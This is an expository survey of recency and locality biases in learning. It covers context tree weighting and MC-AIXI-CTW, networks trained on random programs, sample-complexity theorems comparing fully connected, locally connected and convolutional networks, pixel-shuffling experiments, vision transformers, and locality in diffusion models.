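Here $P_{\text{count}}(n)$ is the probability a single leaf at $n$ would assign to all the bits seen in that context. The other term covers the trees that branch again, with $P_{n0}$ and $P_{n1}$ as the probabilities for the two longer contexts. At depth $D$, only the counting term remains. A new bit affects only the contexts on one path through the tree, so the update takes time proportional to $D$.

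### How recency comes back

In context tree weighting, a tree can use an old bit only after branching on every more recent bit. This strongly biases the method towards recent events, much as the recency heuristic favours recent events when assigning credit for rewards.

To learn the rule that each bit usually matches the bit $r$ places earlier, a tree must branch $r$ times on every path, which gives it $2^r$ leaves. The table compares the description length of this tree, when $D$ is larger than $r$, with the description length of the distance $r$ in the small code used in place of the universal prior.

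| Distance $r$ | Leaves | Bits to describe the tree | Bits to describe the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 32 | 63 | 9 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2,047 | 10 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 2,097,151 | 11 |

Each leaf's probability also has to be estimated from that leaf's own examples, although the rule is the same in every leaf. This is a much stronger bias than a prior weight that halves with every step, which is a penalty of only 20 bits at a distance of 20. Beyond $D$ the bias becomes a hard limit, because no tree can use anything further back.

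The method handles spatial structure badly for the same reason. In a black-and-white digit image stored row by row, a tree must reach 28 bits back to use the pixel above. That requires $2^{28}$ leaves, or about 268 million, whereas the universal learner needed only about five extra bits.

### What MC-AIXI-CTW learned

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on small games without telling it the rules. The depth $D$ counts bits, and every action, observation and reward takes several, so the agent's memory is shorter than $D$ suggests. The table shows $D$ divided by the number of bits per cycle. The last column gives the number of cycles after which the agent's play was optimal or nearly so.

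| Game | Depth in bits | Memory in cycles | Experience in cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | 96 | 8.7 | 2,500 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 32 | 5.3 | 10,000 |
| Tiger | 96 | 8.7 | 25,000 |
| 4 by 4 grid | 96 | 24 | 25,000 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 64 | 2.6 | 500,000 |
| Kuhn poker | 42 | 5.3 | 5,000,000 |

In the cheese maze, a mouse sees only the walls around it. In Tiger, the agent has to work out from unreliable sounds which of two doors hides a tiger. Kuhn poker is played with three cards. The agent matched or outperformed two earlier general learning agents, U-Tree and Active-LZ, in every game where they were compared.

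These games suit a learner with a short memory. In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent repeats rock after winning with it and otherwise plays at random, so only the previous cycle is useful for prediction. In tic-tac-toe, the agent sees the entire board. The grid requires more memory because every cell looks the same, but remembering 24 moves is more than enough for a grid of 16 cells.

A harder test was a version of Pacman in which the agent sees only its immediate surroundings and whatever is in its line of sight. The game has about $10^{60}$ possible states. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run away from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. It also sometimes behaved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts in sight. Each cycle takes 26 bits, so a depth of 96 covers fewer than four cycles. The agent may have had nothing useful in memory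 in these corridors, although Veness and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that the agent adapted to these games "without providing any domain knowledge". The agent was not given the rules, but the researchers chose the memory depth and planning horizon for each game. The design of the trees also reflects an assumption that recent events matter most, which a uniform preference for short programs would not include.

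Veness and colleagues prove that the agent's predictions converge if the environment depends in a fixed way on a limited number of recent cycles and $D$ is large enough. They expect the agent to perform poorly if no tree of limited depth predicts the environment well, and they call it unrealistic to think that it could cope with real images or sound. An agent that records one bit an hour and has a depth of 96 could never learn that a lamp lights a week after a door closes, because the door closed 168 bits earlier and the agent predicts from only the last 96.

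One of their proposed extensions replaces the last $D$ bits with any list of yes-or-no questions about the history. A very small tree could then branch first on "Did the door close a week ago?" The method would stay as fast and lose its recency bias, but somebody would have to choose the questions.

### Training networks on random programs

Another approach is to train a neural network to imitate universal induction. The network learns to predict the outputs of random programs, which requires inferring from the first part of each output what kind of program is running. With unlimited data, a perfect network's predictions would match those of a mixture over programs, because that mixture has the lowest possible average log loss on such data.

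In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) generated their programs in a language with seven instructions. Some move a pointer left or right along a row of memory cells, and the others change the number under the pointer, print it or jump to another part of the program. Each program was limited to at most 1,000 steps, 200 memory cells and 256 printed symbols. The researchers trained several kinds of network for 500,000 training steps, using 128 program outputs in each, or 64 million in total.

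Larger networks generally predicted better. All of them had a lower loss than a rough upper limit on the loss of universal induction, which the researchers calculated from the lengths of the programs. Nobody can compute the actual loss of universal induction, so this doesn't show that the networks beat it. Transformers trained on the programs also did slightly better than chance on 15 other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings.

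The researchers separately trained networks on data from random context trees up to 24 bits deep. The largest transformer predicted as well as context tree weighting, which is optimal for these data. So a network without built-in trees can learn the same recency bias from examples. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length, the transformers failed, while LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, did best.

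A small remaining error can still matter a great deal in rare cases. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) compares an exact mixture with a predictor whose expected total log loss is $\eta$ bits higher. The extra squared error is only of order $\eta$ when averaged over environments according to the prior, but it can be of order $\eta\,2^{K(\mu)}$ in a single environment $\mu$.

Li and Teng's proof uses a predictor that does badly only after a rare beginning. Suppose the beginning has probability $2^{-20}$, about one in a million, and the predictor guesses at random for the next 1,048 bits. This adds at most 0.001 bits to its average total loss. But in a deterministic environment that always begins this way, its total squared error is at least 524. If that environment has a prior weight of about $2^{-20}$, the exact mixture's total squared error there is at most about 14.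 Li and Teng show that a good average score doesn't rule out this kind of failure, but they don't show that trained networks fail this way. A network could do well on average and still miss a rule that is rare in its training data, such as one connecting distant events.

Suwandi extends the result to agents that plan with a learned predictor. Such an agent can steer into situations that the training data rarely covered, which may multiply the error further. He also shows that limited memory sets a lower bound on $\eta$ that training cannot reduce. A network that receives only the last 256 symbols has a hard locality bias in time, even if its training data come from a universal machine.

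### Were the random programs local?

The programs of Grau-Moya and colleagues used memory locally. The pointer moves one cell at a time, so a program needs a hundred moves to reach a cell a hundred places away. The programs' outputs need not be local in time, because a cell can hold a number for the whole run. But programs had only 1,000 steps, which left little time to move long distances along the tape repeatedly.

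A *cellular automaton* is local by definition, because it is a grid of cells that each repeatedly update their state from their own state and those of their neighbours. In a neural cellular automaton, a small neural network computes the update. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, trained language models on 164 million symbols from such automata before training them on text. The models had between 400 million and 3 billion adjustable weights. The extra stage improved their language modelling by up to 6 per cent and made training up to 1.6 times as fast. It also worked better than a first stage with 1.6 billion symbols of ordinary text.

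This shows that data from local rules can help prepare a model for language, but not that locality is the reason. Lee and colleagues note that their data are also statistically similar to language. *Dyck languages*, which consist of correctly nested brackets, are not local in the same way, since an opening bracket can be any distance from its closing bracket. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites an experiment in which a model with a billion weights reached a final loss on text about 0.6 per cent lower when it was trained on nested brackets first.

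*Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) starts from random noise instead. It passes the noise through a series of randomly chosen Turing machines, simple computers whose heads move along a tape one cell at a time. Under certain conditions, each pass brings the data closer to the universal prior, though the data may never match it. As with Grau-Moya's programs, only the machines' movements are local, and their output can relate symbols any distance apart.

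It is not yet clear how much any of this helps language models in the long run. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* finds that repeating ordinary text is more useful than training on the artificial data it tests, even when text is scarce. The models gradually lost what they had learned from the artificial data once training on text began. The paper concludes that putting all the artificial data at the start is a poor way to use them, but not that such data are useless.

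## How many examples does spatial locality save?

Researchers separate the benefit of locality from that of weight sharing by comparing fully connected, locally connected and convolutional networks on the same task. Locally connected networks add only locality to the fully connected design, and convolutional networks then add only weight sharing.

In *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks*, Eran Malach and Shai Shalev-Shwartz compared the two kinds of network on CIFAR-10, using two, four and six layers and various widths. The convolutional networks had a clear advantage regardless of the number of weights, so locality does not help simply by leaving fewer weights to learn.

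### A task made of adjacent pairs

Wang and Wu compared the three networks on rows of $4d$ numbers, each an independent draw from a normal distribution. The function to learn is

$$h^*(x)=\frac1d\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{d}(x_{2i-1}^2-x_{2i}^2)\Big)\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{d}(x_{2d+2i-1}^2-x_{2d+2i}^2)\Big).$$

In each half of the row, the function takes adjacent pairs, subtracts the second square from the first, and adds up the differences. It then multiplies the two totals and divides by $d$. For the inputs 2, 1, 0 and 1, the result is $(4-1)\times(0-1)=-3$. The learner sees each result with random noise of variance $\sigma^2$ added. (Wang and Wu also cap extreme results.)

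A local network can compute this function in stages. The first layer handles each pair, and later layers add up neighbouring totals until only the two halves remain.

The table shows how the number of examples grows with $d$ for a fixed accuracy, leaving out constants and some smaller terms.

| Network | Enough examples | Fewest possible |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | $\log^2 d$ | Not given |
| Locally connected | $d\log^4 d$ | $\sigma^2 d$ |
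| Fully connected | Not given | $\sigma^2 d^2$ |

Ignoring logarithms, the last two rows show that locality alone saves a factor of about $d$. Weight sharing saves roughly another factor of $d$.

The logarithms matter, however. If every omitted constant were 1, $d\log^4 d$ would be smaller than $d^2$ only for $d$ above about 5,500, which means inputs of more than 22,000 numbers. The theorem shows that the saving grows with input size, but it doesn't guarantee any saving for a small image.

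The two bounds also assume different ways of training. The lower bound for fully connected networks applies to *stochastic gradient descent*, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on a few examples at a time. The upper bound for locally connected networks applies to the weights that minimize the sum of the training loss and a penalty on large weights. Wang and Wu do not prove that gradient descent finds these weights.

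### Why a fully connected network needs so many

A fully connected network can imitate a local one. *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks* (Lahoti, Karp and colleagues, 2024) points out that an unrestricted training algorithm could carry out this imitation, so any proof of a lower bound that separates the two networks has to use a property of the algorithm.

Gradient descent treats all rotations of the input alike. A rotation here replaces the inputs with weighted sums of them while keeping all distances between examples the same, which is different from turning a picture on its side. For example, rotating two inputs $a$ and $b$ by 45 degrees gives $(a-b)/\sqrt2$ and $(a+b)/\sqrt2$. If we count reflections as rotations, shuffling the inputs is a special case.

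The argument has four steps:

1. The first layer multiplies an input $x$ by a matrix of weights $A$. If we rotate the input by $U$ and adjust the weights to match, the product stays the same, because $AU^{T}Ux=Ax$.
2. The network then makes the same errors as before, and gradient descent changes the adjusted weights in the matching way. The two networks continue to give the same outputs after every training step.
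3. If the initial weights come from a normal distribution, the adjusted weights are exactly as likely a starting point as the original ones.
4. On average, training therefore works equally well on the original data and on the rotated data.

Cagnetta and colleagues write this out for linear regression. With the inputs as the columns of $X$, the labels in $Y$ and a step size $\eta$, each update is

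$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta X(X^{T}w_t-Y).$$

Replacing $X$ with $UX$ and $w_t$ with $Uw_t$ turns the result into $Uw_{t+1}$, so the solution rotates with the data.

A fully connected network that could learn Wang and Wu's function from a few examples would thus have to learn every rotated version from equally few. In most of these versions, adjacent inputs have no special relation, so the network has to learn from the labels which combinations of inputs matter. A rotation of 1,024 inputs has $1{,}024\times1{,}023/2=523{,}776$ independent angles, and each noisy label gives only limited information about them. The number of angles and the number of examples needed both grow with the square of the number of inputs.

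In a locally connected network, the windows already identify the pairs. Training still treats the two inputs in a window alike, so the network has to learn which square to subtract from which in each pair. With 512 pairs, it has to learn 512 binary choices, which is why the lower bound grows only in proportion to $d$. A convolutional network applies the same weights to every pair, so it does not have to learn each choice separately.

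Cagnetta and colleagues also give an example small enough to check by hand. Each example has $d$ inputs, all zero except one, which is $+1$ or $-1$ and equals the label. Because of the rotation symmetry, a fully connected network's predictions depend only on the inner products between examples, and these are zero for any two examples whose nonzero inputs are in different positions. If a new example's nonzero input is in a position where no training example had one, the network is right only half the time. With fewer than $d/2$ training examples, more than half of new examples are like this, so the network is wrong in more than a quarter of cases.

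Locality alone would not help here. A locally connected network with windows one input wide would also need a separate example for each position, whereas with weight sharing one example would be enough. The gap that the rotation argument shows between convolutional and fully connected networks can therefore be large even when locality contributes nothing.

The argument also depends on the training method. *Adam*, a popular variant of gradient descent that scales each weight's update separately, treats all shuffles of the inputs alike but not all rotations. Specifying a shuffle takes about 6,413 bits for the small digit image, and this number grows only slightly faster than the number of inputs. The same counting argument would therefore give a lower bound of at most about $d\log d$, which is no more than Wang and Wu's upper bound for locally connected networks. Their proof therefore doesn't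 establish that locality saves examples when the fully connected network is trained with Adam.

### A signal in one of many patches

Lahoti and colleagues object that Wang and Wu's task doesn't much resemble vision. In a photograph of a cat, the cat could be anywhere, and the rest of the picture is background. In Wang and Wu's function, every input matters, and Lahoti and colleagues attribute the lower bound to the interaction between the two halves.

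In the paper's own task, each input has $k$ patches of $d$ numbers. One patch, chosen at random, contains a fixed pattern or its negative, and the label is $+1$ for the pattern and $-1$ for the negative. Random noise of variance $\sigma^2$ is added to every number in the input. The learner knows neither the pattern nor which patch contains it.

The table gives their bounds without constants and logarithms. The last column sets $k$ and $d$ to 20 and leaves out $\sigma^2$, so only the ratios between its numbers are meaningful.

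| Network | Fewest possible | Enough | For $k=d=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | $\sigma^2k^2d$ | Not given | At least 8,000 |
| Locally connected | $\sigma^2kd$ | $\sigma^2k(k+d)$ | 400 to 800 |
| Convolutional | Not given | $\sigma^2(k+d)$ | At most 40 |

The number of examples a fully connected network needs includes the factor $k$ twice. For each position of the pattern, the network has to find one direction in the space of all $kd$ inputs, and only one example in $k$ has the pattern in that position. A locally connected network also has to learn the pattern separately for each position, but each time it searches only the $d$ inputs of one patch. A convolutional network learns the pattern once, from all the examples.

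For $k$ patches of $d$ numbers each, locality reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of at least $kd/(k+d)$, which is 10 for 20 patches of 20 numbers. This factor approaches $k$ when $d$ is much larger than $k$. Lahoti and colleagues analyse gradient descent for both the upper and lower bounds, so their comparison, unlike Wang and Wu's, does not depend on an ideal training method. However, their local networks have an advantage that real ones lack, because the pattern always fits exactly into one window.

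All three networks were trained on 10 to 500 examples, each made of 10 or 20 patches of 10 or 20 numbers. Locally connected networks needed 10 to 20 times as many examples as convolutional ones to reach a similar error. In a second set of experiments, the smallest number of examples that brought the error close to the best possible grew with $k$ and $d$ for both local networks, as the theorems predict.

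The experiments measured the saving from weight sharing directly but gave only a rough estimate for locality, because fully connected networks needed too many examples for the researchers to measure. The researchers estimate that these networks need at least 10 to 20 times as many examples as locally connected networks and, by extending the error curves, possibly far more.

### How wide should the window be?

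A locality bias can correctly favor nearby positions but misjudge how far influences reach. Mori and Weber study this in a model with $P$ positions and $D$ numbers at each position. One convolutional network generates the labels and another learns from them. If both have the same window width, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to $D$. If the learner's window is wider, the number grows as $D\log D$, which for $D=1{,}000$ is about seven times as many, ignoring constant factors. With the wider window, training stalls for a while in a state symmetric between a filter and its mirror image, until small random differences in the initial weights break the symmetry.

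This penalty seems much smaller than the factor in Lahoti and colleagues' task. But Mori and Weber keep the number of positions, $P$, fixed as $D$ grows, so any factor that depends only on $P$ is absorbed into the constant. Their result therefore doesn't show that an unlimited window would be almost as good as a small one on a large image.

The model also shows that savings measured on independent inputs may not carry over to images. When positions are uncorrelated, a locally connected network follows exactly the same learning trajectory as a convolutional one but needs $P$ times as many examples. Correlations between positions can reduce this advantage of weight sharing. With learning rates tuned to the length of training, the locally connected network even did better in short runs, though the convolutional network did better in long ones.

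Locality can also change how fast the error falls as the number of examples, $n$, grows. Mori and Weber cite Favero and colleagues, who found in a related model that locality determines the exponent of the learning curve, while translation symmetry does not. To see why the exponent matters, suppose the error falls as $n^{-1/4}$ for one learner and as $n^{-1/2}$ for another. To cut its error by a factor of ten, the first learner needs 10,000 times as many examples, and the second needs 100 times as many.

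Behboodi and Cesa (2024) prove in *On the Sample Complexity of One Hidden Layer Networks* that using smaller windows improves generalisation but limits what a network can express. They derive this trade-off from the uncertainty principle, which implies that a filter confined to a small region cannot also single out a narrow range of spatial frequencies.

### When locality saves computation

A learner may have enough examples to identify a rule and still be unable to find it in a reasonable time. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz show that locality can make the rule feasible to find in their task, where a hidden run of $k$ consecutive bits determines the label. The input has $n$ bits, each $+1$ or $-1$, and $k$ is about $\log n$. The learner knows neither where the run is nor how it determines the label.

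Suppose there are 1,000 bits, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of ten of them. There are 991 ways to choose ten consecutive bits, but about $2.6\times10^{23}$ ways to choose any ten. Each random example rules out about half of the wrong choices. With unlimited computing time, a learner would need about 10 examples to find the right consecutive bits and about 78 to find any ten, plus a few more to be sure. A learner that ignores locality thus needs fewer than 70 extra examples, but if it checks every choice, it has about $10^{20}$ times as many choices to check.

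Gradient descent on a fully connected network does not get around this search. If the initial weights treat all inputs alike, a rule about ten consecutive bits is as hard to learn as a rule about ten scattered ones. A hidden unit's output can correlate noticeably with only a few of the $2.6\times10^{23}$ possible products, because the squares of all these correlations add up to a limited total. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz prove that at the start of training, the average squared gradient of the output weights is at most

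$$c^2q\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

where $q$ is the number of hidden units and $c$ is the largest output a unit can have. With a million units and $c=1$, this is about $4\times10^{-18}$. The gradient then gives practically no indication of how to change the weights. They prove a similar bound for the first layer.

In a network with ten-bit windows, each window can contain only 1,024 patterns. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz choose the initial weights so that each hidden unit responds to exactly one of them. Covering all the patterns takes about $1{,}024\times\ln 1{,}024$, or 7,100, random units on average. Cagnetta and colleagues compare this to collecting a complete set of coupons. The output layer then only has to learn which label goes with each pattern in the right window. Gradient descent does this in a number of steps that grows roughly as $n^3$.

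Weight sharing doesn't help here because the output layer has separate weights for every window, and the proof also works if each window has its own random units.

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz also tested the three networks on rows of handwritten digits, with windows three digits wide. In the first test, the label was whether the sum of the three middle digits was odd or even. The convolutional and locally connected networks did well at every length, but the fully connected network got worse as the rows got longer and was no better than chance with 19 digits. The locally connected network clearly outperformed the convolutional one.

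In the second test, the label depended on the first, middle and last digits. The fully connected network did much better than the other two on short rows, and all three did poorly on long ones. Locality therefore helped only when the relevant digits were next to each other. But these networks had only one hidden layer, so they could not combine distant windows in stages.

If the order of the bits is unknown, a better network does not solve the problem, because the $k$ relevant bits could be anywhere in the input. In 2020 nobody knew a method for finding them whose running time grows only as a fixed power of $n$. However, the proof for fully connected networks uses odd-or-even rules, which are unusually hard to learn because knowing all but one of the relevant bits gives no information about the label. In photographs, part of the relevant information usually helps predict the label, which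 gives gradient descent more signal to learn from.

### What happens when the pixels are shuffled?

Shuffling the pixels of real images tests how much a trained network relies on their arrangement. In *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data*, Ivan (2019) shuffled the pixels of every training and test image in the same way. He compared a convolutional network with a fully connected network consisting of the convolutional network's last layers. The table shows the percentage of test images that each network classified correctly.

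| Images | Convolutional, ordinary | Convolutional, shuffled | Fully connected, ordinary | Fully connected, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 99.5 | 98.2 | 98.7 | 98.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 94.3 | 89.6 | 91.0 | 90.9 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 88.9 | 57.3 | 59.3 | 59.3 |

These accuracies are now out of date, and Ivan considers only the differences relevant. Shuffling hardly affected the fully connected network, as expected from the symmetry argument. The convolutional network lost its advantage and did slightly worse than the fully connected one on all three datasets. The loss was largest on CIFAR-10, where the objects vary in position and background.

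Ivan then varied the amount of shuffling on CIFAR-10. Cutting each picture into a grid of four by four blocks and rearranging them reduced accuracy considerably, even though the pixels within each block stayed together. In another test, Ivan swapped each pixel only with one within a limited distance, and accuracy fell quickly as this distance increased.

Wider windows recovered a little of the lost accuracy. Ivan replaced the stack of convolutional layers with two layers whose windows skipped pixels, so each window spanned a region of 13 by 13 pixels. This network classified 62 per cent of the fully shuffled photographs correctly, more than either of the original networks.

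*Position* (2025), a paper on measures of generalisation in deep learning, reports similar tests with the much deeper convolutional network ResNet-50 and 10,000 MNIST images. The table shows the percentage of test images that the network misclassified under two training methods.

| Order of the pixels | Stochastic gradient descent | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| One shuffle for all images | 6.0 | 4.6 |
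| Independent random shuffles | 46.0 | 43.7 |

Shuffling the pixels the same way in every image nearly tripled the error, but the network still classified about 95 per cent of the digits correctly. A fixed shuffle doesn't remove any information, so the extra errors come from the mismatch between the network's bias and the data. When each image was shuffled independently, a pixel's position no longer carried information, and the error was far higher.

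Transformers can also depend on nearness. *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* tested a transformer that cuts ImageNet pictures into square patches and normally receives each patch's position. Leaving out the positions reduced its accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points. Swapping 25,000 pairs of pixels, the same pairs in every picture, moved almost every pixel and reduced accuracy by 25.2 points, though the decline was slow up to about 10,000 pairs. The transformer thus relied far more on which pixels shared a patch than on where the patch was in the picture.

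None of these shuffling tests isolates the effect of locality. A shuffle also makes weight sharing less useful, because an edge no longer looks the same in different parts of the picture. Training a locally connected network on the same shuffled images would help separate the two effects. The tests also kept the number of training images fixed, so they measure how much a shuffle lowers accuracy but not how many more examples would make up for the loss.

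### How well do real images fit the theorems?

The inputs in Wang and Wu's task are independent and have the same distribution after any rotation, so a learner can discover which inputs belong together only from the labels. In photographs, a learner can also use the resemblance between nearby pixels, even without labels. Gradient descent on a fully connected network would still treat rotated images alike, but the proof that it needs about $d^2$ examples would no longer apply. This does not settle whether such networks learn locality from images.

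Labels of photographs are also only partly local. A patch of fur may be enough to distinguish a cat from a lorry, but distinguishing a cat from a dog may require the shape of the whole head. Lahoti and colleagues study a task with a single relevant patch, and leave pictures with several objects and relations between patches to future work.

A deep local network can nevertheless learn some relations between distant inputs. Wang and Wu prove that about $\log^2 d$ examples are enough for a deep convolutional network to learn a function of a few inputs, wherever those inputs are. If each layer halves the length of the row, the network can select any input by keeping either the left or the right value in each window, which takes 12 layers for 4,096 inputs. Weight sharing keeps the number of weights small, since all the windows in a layer keep the value on the same side.

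In one test, a six-layer convolutional network took a row of 4,096 inputs, and each layer shortened the row by a factor of four. Trained on 400 examples without noise, it learned both a function of nearby inputs and a function of distant ones. A two-layer fully connected network fitted the training examples but failed on new ones. So a convolutional network can need fewer examples than a fully connected one even when the target is not local. To measure how many examples locality itself saves on photographs, researchers would have to train fully connected, locally connected and convolutional networks on increasing numbers of the same images.

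## Can a learner find spatial locality in the data instead?

A learner without a locality bias may be able to catch up by training on more examples. The best-known evidence comes from the *vision transformer*, which Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google introduced in 2020. It divides a picture into patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and passes information between them through an operation called *attention*, which computes from the picture how much each patch matters to every other one, near or far. The network starts with no information about which patches are neighbours, because each position has its own list of adjustable numbers that are initially random.

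After training on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures, vision transformers were a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size. After training on about 300 million pictures, the largest transformer scored 88.6 per cent on ImageNet, against 87.5 for a large convolutional network trained on the same pictures. By then, the numbers representing each patch's position had become similar for nearby patches, so the transformer had learned from the pictures how the patches were arranged.

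These results don't establish a fixed amount of data that can replace a locality bias. Within months, Hugo Touvron and colleagues had trained competitive vision transformers on ImageNet alone, partly by adding altered copies of the pictures. Cropped or shifted copies help the network learn to recognize a cat wherever it appears in the picture, an ability largely built into convolutional networks. A locality bias also doesn't necessarily limit a network's performance on very large datasets. In 2023, Samuel Smith and colleagues trained convolutional networks on about four billion pictures and matched the performance of vision transformers trained with similar amounts of computation.

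A transformer can even do without the locality of patches. The single-pixel version in *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* applied the same weights to every pixel, so it had weight sharing without locality. On small pictures, it classified at least as well as a transformer with patches of 2 by 2 pixels. But using single pixels takes far more computation. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels but 50,176 pixels, so the number of pairs that attention compares rises from 38,416 to about 2.5 billion.

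### Local filters without local wiring

Fully connected networks have much more trouble finding locality in the data than transformers do. Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) note in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks* that fully connected networks develop no convolutional structure when trained on ordinary classification tasks, unless researchers add specially designed penalties.

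Behnam Neyshabur designed one such penalty in 2020. It pushes weak connections to exactly zero, on the principle that a network with fewer connections has a shorter description. The penalty does not depend on distance, but the connections that survived training on photographs were mostly local. The network classified 85 per cent of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, which is unusually good for a fully connected network but below good convolutional ones. A general preference for short descriptions thus led to locality once the learner had suitable data.

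Ingrosso and Goldt looked for the property of the data that makes local filters appear without such a penalty. They generated artificial inputs in which nearby values were correlated, and trained a fully connected network to distinguish short-range correlations from long-range ones. In one version, they pushed the values towards two extremes, which created sharp edges between regions. The network's units then concentrated their weights on small neighbourhoods that together covered the whole input. These filters matched those of a convolutional network trained on the same task.

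When the inputs had the same kind of pairwise correlations but no sharp edges, the units' weights spread over the whole input in waves. If correlations are the same everywhere and the data contain no other structure, nothing in the data distinguishes one place from another, and waves are the natural building blocks. An edge, however, occurs at a particular place, and detecting it requires statistics of more than two values at a time. Batterman and Woodward also consider such statistics essential for recognising objects.

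The experiment shows that gradient descent can find locality by itself, but only on data designed for the purpose. Photographs also contain edges, among other things, but fully connected networks trained to classify them have not become convolutional in the same way.

### Why don't image generators copy their training pictures?

Diffusion models offer a sharper test, because one can calculate exactly what an unrestricted learner would do. At each step of generation, the network receives a noisy picture and estimates the clean one, and training minimises the average squared error of these estimates. Suppose there are $N$ training pictures $\varphi_1,\ldots,\varphi_N$, and a noisy picture $x$ consists of $\sqrt{\alpha}$ times one of them plus random noise of variance $1-\alpha$. The best possible estimate is then a weighted average of the training pictures,

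$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\varphi_i,\qquad w_i\propto\exp\left(-\frac{\|x-\sqrt{\alpha}\,\varphi_i\|^2}{2(1-\alpha)}\right).$$

The weight $w_i$ is the probability that $x$ came from picture $i$. As the noise decreases, almost all the weight moves to the nearest training picture. The estimate pulls $x$ towards that picture, which raises the picture's weight further, so generation ends with a copy of it.

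For example, a training set might contain one all-white picture and one all-black picture, with pixel values of $+1$ and $-1$. If five of nine pixels at $\alpha=0.8$ are as bright as a white picture's would be on average at this noise level, and the other four are correspondingly dark, the majority of one pixel makes white about 3,000 times as probable as black.

Trained diffusion models do produce new pictures, so they can't have reached the exact optimum of their training objective. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, proposed that the architecture prevents them from reaching it. Convolutional networks estimate each pixel from a limited neighbourhood, in the same way everywhere. Kamb and Ganguli worked out the best possible estimates under each of these restrictions.

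| Restriction on the network | Pictures it can generate |
|---|---|
| None | Copies of training pictures |
| Translation symmetry | Shifted copies of training pictures |
| Locality | Mosaics of patches from different pictures, each patch in its original place |
| Both | Mosaics of patches from any picture and any place |

With locality, the model estimates separately for each pixel which training picture that pixel's neighbourhood came from, and it can match distant pixels to different pictures. Kamb and Ganguli prove that if the process converges, each finished pixel equals the central pixel of the training patch that its surroundings most resemble.

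With the black and white training pictures and a window of 3 by 3 pixels, this condition means every pixel has the majority colour in its window. Many pictures satisfy it. If a picture is 32 pixels wide and its edges wrap around, one can divide it into 16 pairs of adjacent columns and colour each pair either black or white. At least six of the nine pixels in every window then match the central one. These vertical stripes alone make 65,536 pictures, only two of which were in the training set.

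### How well does the architectural account predict?

Kamb and Ganguli tested their calculation on individual pictures. They gave the same initial noise to their formula and to a trained convolutional network, and compared the results pixel by pixel. The networks had learned from digits, clothing, CIFAR-10 photographs or faces. Agreement, measured by $r^2$, had a median of between 0.89 and 0.96, depending on the network and the dataset. (A value of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is no better than predicting the average value everywhere.)

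The formula reproduced some of the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs and shirts with three sleeves. Late in generation, the window is less than about five pixels wide, so one part of the picture turns into a leg without information about how many legs the rest of the picture already has.

Kamb and Ganguli couldn't derive the window size for these predictions from their theory, so they calibrated it to the trained networks and found that it shrank as generation proceeded. Their results therefore show that locality can explain the pictures, but not that the architecture caused the locality.

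Two of their own tests made that less certain. One used a *U-Net*, a convolutional network that shrinks a picture and then enlarges it, so its neighbourhoods can cover the whole picture. For faces, the version of the theory without translation symmetry predicted this network better. The U-Net had apparently learned where each pixel was, perhaps because eyes and mouths are in similar places in all the training pictures. In the other test, the U-Net also had attention layers, which connect distant parts of the picture directly. The local theory still reached a median $r^2$ of 0.77 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.48 for the formula that copies training pictures. Most of the local behaviour therefore remained after the architectural restriction was removed.

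### The case for the data

Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, argue that networks learn this behaviour from correlations between pixels. Their starting point is the *Wiener filter*, the best denoiser among those that only add up weighted pixels. After subtracting the average picture, and apart from an overall scaling, it multiplies the noisy picture by

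$$W=U\,\mathrm{diag}\left(\frac{\lambda_i^2}{\lambda_i^2+\sigma^2}\right)U^{T}.$$

The columns of $U$ are the *principal components* of the dataset, patterns in which its pixels tend to vary together. Pattern $i$ has variance $\lambda_i^2$, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The filter keeps patterns that are much stronger than the noise and suppresses the others.

The formula contains correlations but no distances, as a calculation with two pixels shows. Each pixel has variance 1, and the last two columns give the weights the filter uses to estimate the clean value of one pixel.

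| Correlation between the pixels | Noise variance | Weight on the pixel itself | Weight on the other pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.03 |

When noise is heavy, a pixel's own noisy value is only slightly more useful for estimating it than another pixel that is strongly correlated with it, but the other pixel matters much less when noise is weak. In photographs, the strongly correlated pixels are mostly nearby, so the filter uses a neighbourhood that shrinks as the noise decreases, much like the windows that Kamb and Ganguli measured. The filter can be local even if the individual patterns in $U$ are waves that stretch across the whole picture, because the waves mostly cancel away from the pixel being estimated. Pairwise correlations can therefore be enough for a local denoiser, although they weren't enough for Ingrosso and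 Goldt's local filters.

Lukoianov and colleagues measured how strongly each output pixel of trained networks responds to each input pixel. On CIFAR-10, a U-Net and a *diffusion transformer*, which uses attention between patches, had similar response patterns, and both resembled those of the Wiener filter. On centred portraits, the patterns depended on the pixel's location and followed correlations between facial features, such as the two eyes, rather than forming simple neighbourhoods.

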